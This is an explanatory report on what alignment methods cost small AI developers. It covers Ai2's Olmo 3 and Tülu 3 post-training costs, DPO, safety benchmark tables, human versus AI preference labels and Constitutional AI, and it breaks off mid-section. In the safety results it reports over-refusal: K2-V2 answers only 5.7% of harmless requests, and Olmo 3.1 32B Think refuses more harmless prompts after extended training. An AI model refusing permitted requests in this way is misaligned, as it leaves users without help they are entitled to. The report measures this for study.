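# Whether small AI developers could afford and adopt alignment methods

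## What it means to package alignment for a small developer

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. In practice, developers train a model on examples of good answers, have people or other models judge its outputs, search for inputs that make it misbehave, and study its internal workings. A few large companies developed most of these techniques, and they could pay for raters, testers and researchers that other developers can rarely afford.

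Far more teams than those few companies now build or modify AI models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of an expert workshop, cites a count by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. The site held about 160,000 repositories of generative models in January 2023 and 1.57 million in November 2024. Many of those are probably minor variants that hardly anyone uses. But if highly capable AI becomes cheap to train, its safety will depend on what many teams do, and therefore on whether the large companies' methods reach them in a usable form. Packaging a method means turning it into a dataset, program, finished model or service that a team can use without repeating the research behind it.

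### How developers train and test a model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer runs a very large body of text through a neural network and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report pretraining the public Swiss model of the same name on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining usually takes most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The resulting model will continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

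Post-training follows pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant with chosen behaviour. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The Apertus team used roughly four million such examples. "Fine-tuning" more broadly means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

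Imitation gives the model good answers to copy but no bad ones to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a comparison by having people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Their recorded choices are called preference data. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a numerical score. The first model then writes new answers, and training shifts it towards the ones that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd text that scores highly but that no person would prefer.

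Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that this last step takes a lot of computing power and is sensitive to its settings, and that practitioners often choose direct methods instead. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. But DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, including the preferred one, and push the model towards text that resembles neither.

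Human judgements are difficult to obtain for a team with no budget for raters. The Apertus team scored most answers with an existing reward model and used a language model as judge for ideologically controversial prompts. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) describes a later arrangement with the Swiss company Proton that gives the researchers access to feedback volunteered by users of Proton's assistant, Lumo.

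Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly. A tester might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, or build up to it over several turns of conversation. Automated systems now do some of this, with one model playing the hostile user. Red-teaming produces a list of failures, which the developer must still fix by further training or by blocking certain inputs.

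Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many features, some of which seem to correspond to ideas a person would recognise. Training sparse autoencoders takes extra computing power, but other researchers can avoid this by using a public release such as Google's Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

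The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. To measure the lost performance, a developer can train the same starting model with and without a safety measure and compare the scores. The Apertus team made this comparison for a legal measure rather than a safety one, removing training examples whose licences did not permit their use. The average over 13 benchmarks fell 5.8%, from 0.443 to 0.417. On a strictly scored version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score roughly halved, while a test of truthfulness improved slightly. A small drop in the average can therefore include a large loss on a task that a particular user needs.

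### Who counts as a small developer

A small developer here is any team that trains or modifies AI models without the budget or specialist safety staff of a leading company, so the term covers teams in very different positions.

The most common case is probably a team that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Artificialy, a company in the Swiss canton of Ticino, did this for the cantonal administration, which needed to translate confidential documents on its own machines. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the company trained the smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, in stages on increasingly curated language data, ending with manually translated texts and human feedback. The model's score on the company's translation benchmark rose from 90% to 94%, compared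 with 92% for the unmodified 70-billion-parameter model. EPFL mentions no safety tests, and there may have been little need for them in a translation tool on a closed network with about 100 employees as its first users. But errors could do much more harm in a medical model, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* lists MeditronFO, a framework for building such models, among the applications researchers have built on Apertus.

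Other small developers train modestly sized models from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, trains its Olmo models this way and publishes the whole process. Its latest suite, released on November 30, 2026, has five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. These are base models, so anyone who wants an assistant has to do the post-training themselves.

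Apertus also belongs in this group, although a project that used up to 4,096 GPUs on a national supercomputer can only loosely be called small. Its technical report lists a core team of 17 people and several dozen contributors. The project's leaders do not aim to compete with the leading companies, and Ibrahim (2026) finds in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that weaknesses on key tasks still limit the model's competitiveness. However, Ai2 and the Apertus team control every stage of development. They can, for instance, filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, while a company like Artificialy has to work with the model as released.

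The last kind of small developer is a future team, perhaps a start-up or a university group, that could afford to train general AI. It would have as much control over training as Ai2 has, but its system's failures could do far more damage, and the system might not resemble a language model.

### The forms a package can take

François and colleagues sort open safety tools by where developers use them: data for tuning and testing, tuning methods, filters, evaluation, and monitoring after release. They exclude RLHF and similar training methods, reasoning that most of these are not specific to safety. That is a large omission for a small developer, because post-training shapes most of the behaviour users see. Full recipes fill part of the gap by providing the data, code, settings and order of steps needed to repeat a training process. Ai2 published one of the most complete recipes in November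 2025 with its *Olmo 3* model family, releasing what it calls the entire "model flow".

| Form | What the developer receives | Example | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Example answers, or preference data | BeaverTails, 60,000 examples of helpful and harmful text | Select, relabel and train |
| Code library | Programs that carry out a training method | Hugging Face's TRL | Find data, choose settings |
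| Full recipe | Data, code, settings and order of steps | Olmo 3 | Repeat the steps on its own model |
| Aligned base model | A starting model with safe behaviour already trained in | Apertus 8B Instruct | Preserve that behaviour through further training |
| Guard model | A separate classifier for inputs or outputs | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Run it beside the main model, set its limits |
| Testing tool | Test prompts or simulated attackers, with scoring | HarmBench, PyRIT | Interpret the failures and fix them |
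| Outside service | Filtering or testing by another organisation | Mistral's moderation service | Pay, and judge whether the service fits |

These forms are not always compatible. Safety datasets use different categories of harm, so a team combining two may have to relabel one, which François and colleagues say can be costly. Existing filters mostly handle English text in chatbots. The lack of standards hurts users of open models most, since most companies that sell access to a closed model include some filtering.

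Some kinds of work are also easier to package than others. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed 23 people about open-source machine learning software and concluded that tasks are standardised first when they are modular, detailed and much the same everywhere. For example, programmers built shared software early for matrix differentiation, the calculus at the core of training, which takes many steps but hardly varies between models. Handling datasets, by contrast, takes few steps but varies from case to case. Their evidence dates from 2022 and does not concern safety tools. If the pattern carries over, a preference-training algorithm or a guard model should be easier to package than the work of choosing a data mixture or deciding whether a model is safe enough for a clinic.

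### What a package costs each user

A simple model helps to separate the costs:

cost per user = D/n + A + R + V

- D is the discovery cost, the cost of finding a method that works, including all the attempts that failed. It is divided among the n developers who use the method.
- A is the adaptation cost, what each user spends to make the published method work on its own model.
- R is the running cost, the compute and data that the final run uses.
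- V is the checking cost, what each user spends to find out whether the method worked on its own model.

Publication spreads D over more users. It can lower the other three terms, through clear instructions for example, but every user still pays them.

Suppose a company spends $3 million finding a reliable way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then publishes the method. Each developer that uses it spends $20,000 on staff time to adapt it, $2,000 on the training run and $15,000 on checking the result.

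| Users (n) | D/n | A + R + V | Cost per user | Share due to A and V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000,000 | $37,000 | $3,037,000 | 1% |
| 10 | $300,000 | $37,000 | $337,000 | 10% |
| 100 | $30,000 | $37,000 | $67,000 | 52% |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $37,000 | $40,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | $300 | $37,000 | $37,300 | 94% |

With one user, discovery is nearly the whole cost. With 10,000 users, each user's share of it is close to zero, and the cost per user cannot fall below $37,000. Halving the price of compute would then save each user $1,000, while halving the checking cost would save $7,500. These numbers are made up, and for a large model the running cost could easily exceed all the other costs combined. The general point holds as long as A and V do not shrink as n grows.

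Some evidence suggests that adapting even a good package takes substantial work. The Apertus team built its fine-tuning data partly from two of Ai2's published collections, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but still went through eight rounds of adjusting the mixture and testing the model. It also had to filter the data for licences and remove the names of other AI developers, which might have confused the model about its own origin. The team also found translations of hundreds of benchmark problems in the training data, which would have inflated the model's scores if left in.

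Users can share part of V. Ai2 says that independent researchers have used its open releases to uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. Everyone who starts from the same model benefits from these findings. But fine-tuning produces a new model, and how much safety it needs depends on its use. The Apertus developers explicitly leave this use-specific work to users, advising that the model "should only be deployed after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing."

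D/n is a way of assigning cost and not usually a price, because whoever downloads a free recipe pays none of D. Somebody else paid it, and has to keep paying as models change and old methods stop working. That funding can be fragile. GeekWire reported that the Fund for Science and Technology, a major funder of Ai2, was moving from general annual funding to individual proposals, and that people familiar with the matter expected it to favour applications over open foundation models. The fund said its strategy was still under development, and Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. GeekWire also reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff, including the core of the Olmo effort, have joined Microsoft. The count n includes only developers who apply a method, so download figures can overstate it. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but one team can download a model many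 times, and many who download it never train anything.

### Affordable and adopted

A developer can afford a method if the money and staff it has for the project can cover A + R + V and any fee. Staff time counts, so a free tool that takes a specialist three months to set up is out of reach for a team with no specialist. A developer adopts a method when it applies the method to a model that it then releases or uses.

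Small developers may not adopt an alignment method even when they can afford it. A team might leave out a guard model that is free to download and cheap to run because no customer asked for it or because the first attempt to install it failed. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found that small differences in ease of use were enough to move their interviewees from one training framework, TensorFlow, to another, PyTorch.

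Small developers may adopt methods they cannot fully afford as often as they pass up methods they can afford. In the invented example, a team with $25,000 could pay for adaptation and the final run but would have only $3,000 left for checks that cost $15,000. It might well go ahead anyway, and could truthfully say that it had used the published safety recipe, but it would not know whether the recipe had worked.

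## What it costs to run an open post-training recipe

Ai2 has published enough about its training to supply actual figures for most of the terms in the cost model. Its recipe for Olmo 3 grew out of the one in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants and released the data, code and settings along with the finished models. *Tülu 3* noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data at the time.

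Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which first writes a long chain of reasoning. Both versions go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning.

### The three training stages

Ai2 used 2.15 million prompts with answers for the supervised fine-tuning of Instruct, covering chat, mathematics, code, science and outside tool use. Larger models wrote many of the answers. Ai2 also started Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, which raised the average score of an intermediate 7B version on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8.

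DPO takes in the fine-tuned model and a set of preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues chose a length-normalised form of it, partly because it was simpler and cheaper to experiment with than reinforcement learning from a reward model, and Ai2 kept that form. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − (β/|y_r|) · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

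- x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x. π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
- |y_c| and |y_r| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Dividing by them gives an average change per token, so that a long answer does not count for more just because it is long.
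- β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a large β, a small change in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down, and the model stays closer to where it started. Ai2 set β to 5.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.1 per token and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.2. The gap is 0.3, multiplying it by β gives 1.5, and the loss falls to 0.20. Lowering the chosen answer's by 0.1 and the rejected answer's by 0.4 would give the same loss. Because the loss depends only on the gap, DPO can make both answers less likely.

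Ai2 produced many of its DPO pairs without paying anyone to label them. It took the chosen answer from a 32B Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 0.6B Qwen model, assuming that the larger model nearly always does better. The contrast between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen one. A development version of 7B Think started with a benchmark average of 70.3, which fell to 64.5 when Ai2 trained it only to imitate the larger model's answers but rose to 72.9 when Ai2 used the same answers as the chosen side of DPO pairs.

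These pairs mostly reflect a difference in ability. Researchers originally used preference training to bring models closer to human values, but Ai2 describes its version as a way to get capability gains that imitation can no longer provide. A small developer that runs this stage as published will probably get a more capable model, but not necessarily a better-behaved one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues introduced as the final step of Tülu 3. It replaces the reward model with a check that a program can carry out, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In Ai2's version, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and a verifier scores each one. The training signal for an answer is its score minus the average score of the eight:

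A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_8)

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero, and Ai2 discards the group. Programs check the mathematics, run the code against test cases and check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. Programs can't check open-ended chat this way, so a language model scores those answers between 0 and 1. Ai2 also dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model and reports that training stayed stable without it.

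### Where safety enters

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both draw their safety training examples from three datasets: CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model should decline, and WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which include disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. According to Lambert and colleagues, these datasets supplied 110,983 of Tülu 3's 939,344 supervised fine-tuning prompts, or 11.8%. They supplied almost the same number for Olmo 3 Instruct, 110,295, but this was only 5.1% of the total because the mixture was more than twice as large. Safety made up 10.3% of the Instruct preference pairs. For Olmo 3 32B Think, it made up 3.8% of the fine-tuning mixture and 5.9% of the preference pairs. Neither version of Olmo 3 has a safety category in its reinforcement learning data.

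During development, Ai2 tracked the average score on six safety tests, which total about 4,500 prompts. Most of the prompts are harmful requests, and many use known jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals). Two of the tests also include harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much. A guard model, WildGuard, grades the answers, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
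|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (longer reinforcement learning) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning produces most of the safety gains in the Tülu and Instruct models, and the later stages usually reverse a little of them. Some individual scores change more than the averages. In the WildJailbreak test, 32B Instruct refused 83.5% of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning but 51.5% after DPO, while the share of harmless requests resembling them that it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. The Qwen model that supplied the chosen answers for DPO refuses only 25.7% of the harmful requests, so Olmo may have become more lenient partly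 by training on its answers.

The Think models score much lower, although their safety prompts come from the same three datasets. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for those prompts, and a 32B model distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs) averages only 63.6, so R1 may be part of the reason here too. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning of 32B Think for another 21 days, and the safety average rose by almost 15 points. This stage used no safety data, so the rise was a side effect, which Ai2 does not explain. Part of the rise came from the model refusing more often, even when prompts were harmless. It answered 92.3% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 99.7%.

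A model can also get a high safety average while being nearly useless on sensitive topics. K2-V2, another openly documented model, had the highest safety average, 88.5, in Ai2's comparison of large Think-type models. It refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

The scores may overstate the model's safety, because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak are training sources for Olmo, each has a sister test among the six, and the grader comes from the same research as WildGuardMix. Ai2 removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but the model was still trained on similar styles of attack. The results hold up fairly well on StrongReject, a jailbreak test that Ai2 kept out of development, where 32B Instruct scored 91.7 and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 84.6. Another held-out test consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant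 to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. 32B Instruct answered about two thirds correctly, so the recipe leaves dangerous knowledge in place even though it teaches the model to refuse. None of the tests measures whether a model deceives its user or misuses a tool, even though Ai2 trained Instruct on twice as many tool-use examples as safety examples.

The alignment tax of the safety data seems small, but the evidence is limited. In an early experiment for Instruct, Ai2 added safety examples to a base mixture of 100,000 examples, and the average over eight capability benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0, mostly because of a drop on a coding test. In the corresponding experiment for Think, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9.

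### What the final runs cost

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the computing time behind each stage of Olmo 3 in hours on Nvidia's H100 GPU. The dollar figures below use Ai2's rate of $2 per H100 hour. At $3 an hour, they would be 50% higher.

| Stage (H100 hours) | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning for Instruct | 167 | 647 | none |
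| DPO | 225 | 775 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,777 | 5,706 | 95,900 |
| **Version-specific total** | **4,169** | **7,128** | **96,561** |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $8,300 | $14,300 | $193,000 |
| Shared supervised fine-tuning for Think | 2,409 | 18,070 | 18,070 |
| Cost with the shared stage | $13,200 | $50,400 | $229,000 |

The totals for each version exclude the fine-tuning on reasoning examples that Instruct and Think share, because Morrison and colleagues count it as part of the shared base model. That base model took 1,120,912 hours at 32B, or $2.24 million, nearly all of it for pretraining. A developer that starts from someone else's base model avoids the pretraining cost. It could also skip the shared fine-tuning and go straight to Instruct, losing the few benchmark points mentioned above.

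These sums cover every behaviour that post-training instils, and safety is only a small part of them. If each training example costs the same, the safety examples account for roughly $230 of the $14,300 for 32B Instruct, or about $1,600 once the shared stage is included. Both estimates are probably too high, because refusals tend to be much shorter than answers to mathematical problems. The compute for safety training therefore costs very little for a team that is already running the recipe.

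Reinforcement learning is the expensive stage, mainly because of the work of generating answers. For 32B Think, the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them consumed 87% of the energy used in version-specific training. The GPUs that update the model were idle about three quarters of the time. Instruct generates much shorter answers and trains for fewer steps, so its version-specific training took 7% of the hours. A small developer that does not need long reasoning can save a lot at this stage and, on Ai2's tests, also gets a model that is better at refusing.

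### What it cost to find the settings

Development, rather than the final runs, took 82.2% of the 8.34 million H100 hours spent on Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues count as development trials of settings, failed runs, experiments with data mixtures, and ablations (runs that leave out one ingredient to measure its effect). Development's share was 68.5% in pretraining and over 91% in every post-training stage.

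| Stage | Hours, final runs | Hours, all runs | Ratio | All runs at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14 | $599,000 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 34.5 | $135,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 12 | $2,825,000 |
| All post-training | 138,382 | 1,779,534 | 13 | $3,559,000 |

Development made up 97.1% of the DPO total, which was about 34.5 times as large as the final runs. This was the highest ratio of the three stages, but DPO was also the cheapest stage. The final DPO runs for all four models together cost under $4,000, so it made sense to try many variants.

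Subtracting the final runs leaves about $3.3 million for finding the post-training recipe, close to the invented $3 million in the earlier example. Salaries would come on top. So would the synthetic training data, which took a further 4.9 million hours on AMD processors at Frontier, a US government supercomputer. (AMD hours and H100 hours are not equivalent, so the $2 price does not carry over.)

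Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10–23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. Heavy experimentation may therefore not be specific to research institutes such as Ai2.

### What a published recipe saves

Users of a published recipe can skip at least part of this search. Ai2 itself benefited in this way when it took the safety prompts for Olmo 3 from Tülu 3. It is harder to say how much of the search a new user must repeat, because the development hours don't separate inventing the method from adjusting it to particular models.

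Most of the saving from reusing a recipe seems to be real within one model family, judging by Ai2's own move from 7B to 32B. Ai2 developed its recipe on models of 7B or smaller and then quickly applied it to the larger one. Post-training the first 32B Think model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Renting the whole cluster for that time would have cost $442,000, though some stages used only part of it. In the supervised stage, Ai2 tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and merged two of the resulting models into one. The four runs together took about twice as many hours as the two it kept, compared with a ratio of 14 for supervised fine-tuning over the whole project.

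Developers who switch to a different base model have to repeat more of the search for good training settings. Ai2 writes that the theory of post-training, particularly of reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict good settings, so it has to run several experiments for each base model. The best learning rate for DPO differed by a factor of 12.5 even between two versions of its own 7B model. The best amount of preference data also varied by benchmark. Performance on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while performance on a mathematics benchmark kept improving beyond that.

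Some of the data also depend on the model being trained. For 7B Think, Ai2 removed reinforcement learning prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, because it would learn little from them. A weaker or stronger model would need a different selection. Lambert and colleagues built part of their preference data by comparing their own fine-tuned model's answers with those of other models. To do the same, a team starting from a different model would have to generate and judge new answers.

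For a small model, the repeated search can still be affordable. One DPO run on 7B Instruct costs about $450, so ten attempts with different settings would cost about $4,500. Ten attempts at the reinforcement learning stage would cost about $75,000, and a team might reasonably skip that stage. Its model would be considerably worse at math, since reinforcement learning raised 7B Instruct's score on one competition test from 23.5% to 44.3%. However, the average safety score fell by 2.3 points during that stage.

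Each attempt also needs testing. Ai2 estimates that evaluation took 10–20% of its compute while it was developing the recipe on 7B models. Staff also tested the candidate models by asking them questions, and sometimes preferred one with lower benchmark scores. A small team needs skilled people to make that judgement.

### Libraries and hosted training

The code that comes with a recipe can save a developer as much as the settings do. Ai2's post-training library, Open Instruct, contains the programs for DPO and reinforcement learning, and another library, OLMo-core, handles pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Moving supervised fine-tuning from Open Instruct to OLMo-core made it eight times as fast. In reinforcement learning, the largest gain came from updating the model while it was still writing answers instead of waiting for it to finish, as the older code did. One pass through the data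 for a 7B Think model had taken 14 days on nine machines with eight GPUs each, and with the new code it took seven days on five machines. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost fell from about $48,000 to $13,000. Anyone can download the new code for free.

Developers who do not want to follow Ai2's recipe can use other libraries. Hugging Face's TRL offers ready-made programs for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. OpenRLHF and verl concentrate on reinforcement learning spread over many GPUs, where coordination is hardest. Unsloth reduces fine-tuning's memory use so that smaller models fit on a single GPU, and AlignTune lets developers use both TRL and Unsloth through one interface. All of these libraries automate only the mechanics of training, and they do not warn a team that leaves safety examples out of its data.

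With a hosted service such as Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, the customer writes the training procedure and supplies the data, and the company runs the training on its own GPUs. Ai2's figures give a baseline for judging the price of such a service. Supervised fine-tuning of 7B Instruct processed 3.4 billion tokens in 167 GPU hours, which comes to $334, or about 10 cents per million tokens. At 32B, with the same data, it comes to about 38 cents per million. A hosted service that charges more than this can still be cheaper for a small team, because few teams could keep rented GPUs as busy as Ai2 does, and a week of an engineer's time costs more than the whole 7B run.

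## Replacing paid human raters with AI feedback

Ai2 avoided a large cost by building many of its preference pairs without human raters. A developer that wants human comparisons usually buys them from a data company. Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, describes how such a purchase works in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF.

### Buying human judgements

The buyer and the vendor first agree on written instructions, which can be long and full of priorities and borderline cases. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and the vendor delivers the results in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a small contract lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000. The buyer uses the early weeks for calibration, inspecting the data and narrowing down what it wants, and usually discards a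 larger share of these batches than of later ones. If all goes well, the data visibly improves the model by week four or five.

A team's first attempt at buying human preference data may not go well. The data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. The team therefore needs a reasonably good model for the raters to judge, code that can train on each batch, and tests that show whether the batch helped. Without these, it can't tell the vendor what to change while the contract runs, and it spends the last weeks paying for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks that even established buyers probably spend millions of dollars on data that is never used for a final model.

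Newcomers also have trouble getting good service. Vendors can organise only a limited number of skilled raters, and they favour customers with large budgets, influential names or the prospect of bigger orders later. Buyers have to book weeks ahead for work in popular subjects such as mathematics and coding. Some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, so a small developer that bought a good dataset might be unable to share it.

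Small developers have little human preference data to reuse. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Any team can download them, but they contain answers from other models, so they are less useful than new comparisons of answers from the team's own model.

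### The price gap

In another chapter, *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. A judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. At these prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 with human raters, and sometimes over $1 million, but under $1,000 with a model. A team that changes its mind about what counts as a good answer has to pay for new labels, and most small developers can afford to do that only with AI labels.

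Human data can cost far more than the compute used to train on it. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training the leading models released that year. This ratio probably overstates the relative cost of data, because it compares labelling companies' revenue with the cost of final training runs only. If final runs are 10–23% of a leading company's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated, total research compute costs more than the data. In an example closer to a small developer's position, Zhu and Kang report that training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute. They estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000, assuming $100 each.

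### How Constitutional AI works

The best-known way to replace human raters comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a five-step method to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels saying which answers were harmful.

1. **Write the principles.** The researchers wrote 16 short principles for each part of the process. One asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
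2. **Critique and revise.** A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and complies. The researchers then prompt it to say what is harmful about its answer, using a principle drawn at random, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. The new answer explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it. They repeated the cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts.
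3. **Train on the revisions.** The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.
4. **Choose between two answers.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and picks (A) or (B) as in a multiple-choice test.
5. **Train on the choices.** The choices become preference data for a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

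In the fourth step, the researchers recorded how strongly the feedback model leaned towards an answer as well as which one it picked:

label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

The feedback model gives each of the two options a probability, and the label is the first option's share of their total. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the label is 0.75. These soft labels worked much better than labeling the chosen option 1 and the other 0. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without that limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

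The AI labels replaced only the human judgements of harm. People still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. Those comparisons would cost $135,000 to over $1.35 million at 2026 prices.

Raters who compared the finished models found the constitutional one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison favoured the constitutional model, because people had labelled the older harm data under instructions that tended to reward evasive answers, while the raters were told to prefer answers that explain their objection. The model trained on human labels therefore did worse partly because it had been trained towards an outdated goal, which weakens the evidence that AI labels are better. AI labels still had a practical advantage, since Anthropic could change the goal by rewriting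 a few sentences, while a new set of human labels would have taken time and money.

Too much training with this method made the model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage this.

Because the principles are plain text, other developers can easily substitute their own. The Apertus team used principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

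### Trying it on small models

Anthropic's model had about 52 billion parameters, and a small model may be too weak to critique its own answers well. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) describes one researcher's reproduction of Constitutional AI on Meta's Llama 3-8B, using 10,000 revised answers and 5,000 preference pairs for training. GPT-4o labeled the preferred answer in each pair, and direct preference optimization (DPO) replaced reinforcement learning. At a cent each, labels for the full set of 6,000 pairs would have cost at most $60.

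The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's score on a conversation test fell by 9.8%, and about four fifths of this loss came in the second turn. Some answers also ended by repeating the same polite goodbye over and over. Zhang traced this repetition to the revision step. Many of the model's rewritten answers contained strings of repeated emojis, and the model learned to imitate them.

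Zhang suggests that the ability to learn from self-criticism may appear only in larger models. A single run on one model size can't establish that, and the immediate cause of the collapse was dirty training data that a simple filter might have caught. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, likewise attributes this sort of collapse mostly to training a model on its own unfiltered output.

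How well self-critique works depends on the choice of model as well as its size. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that it removed much of the harm from the answers of two Llama-based models but did little for Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, which often failed to identify harmful answers. All the models had been edited to remove their refusal behaviour. This lowered Gemma's and Qwen's scores on tests of knowledge and morality more than the Llama-based models' scores, so Gemma and Qwen might do better unedited. A small team should still read a sample of the critiques before it trains on the results.

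### A company method rebuilt in the open

Anthropic and other leading companies also use character training, which shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values as well as what it refuses, but they have not disclosed the full details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version and releases the code, data and trained models. The paper applies the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 11 personas for each.

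The process starts with a hand-written constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The team wrote several prompts for each statement and had a larger model generate more.

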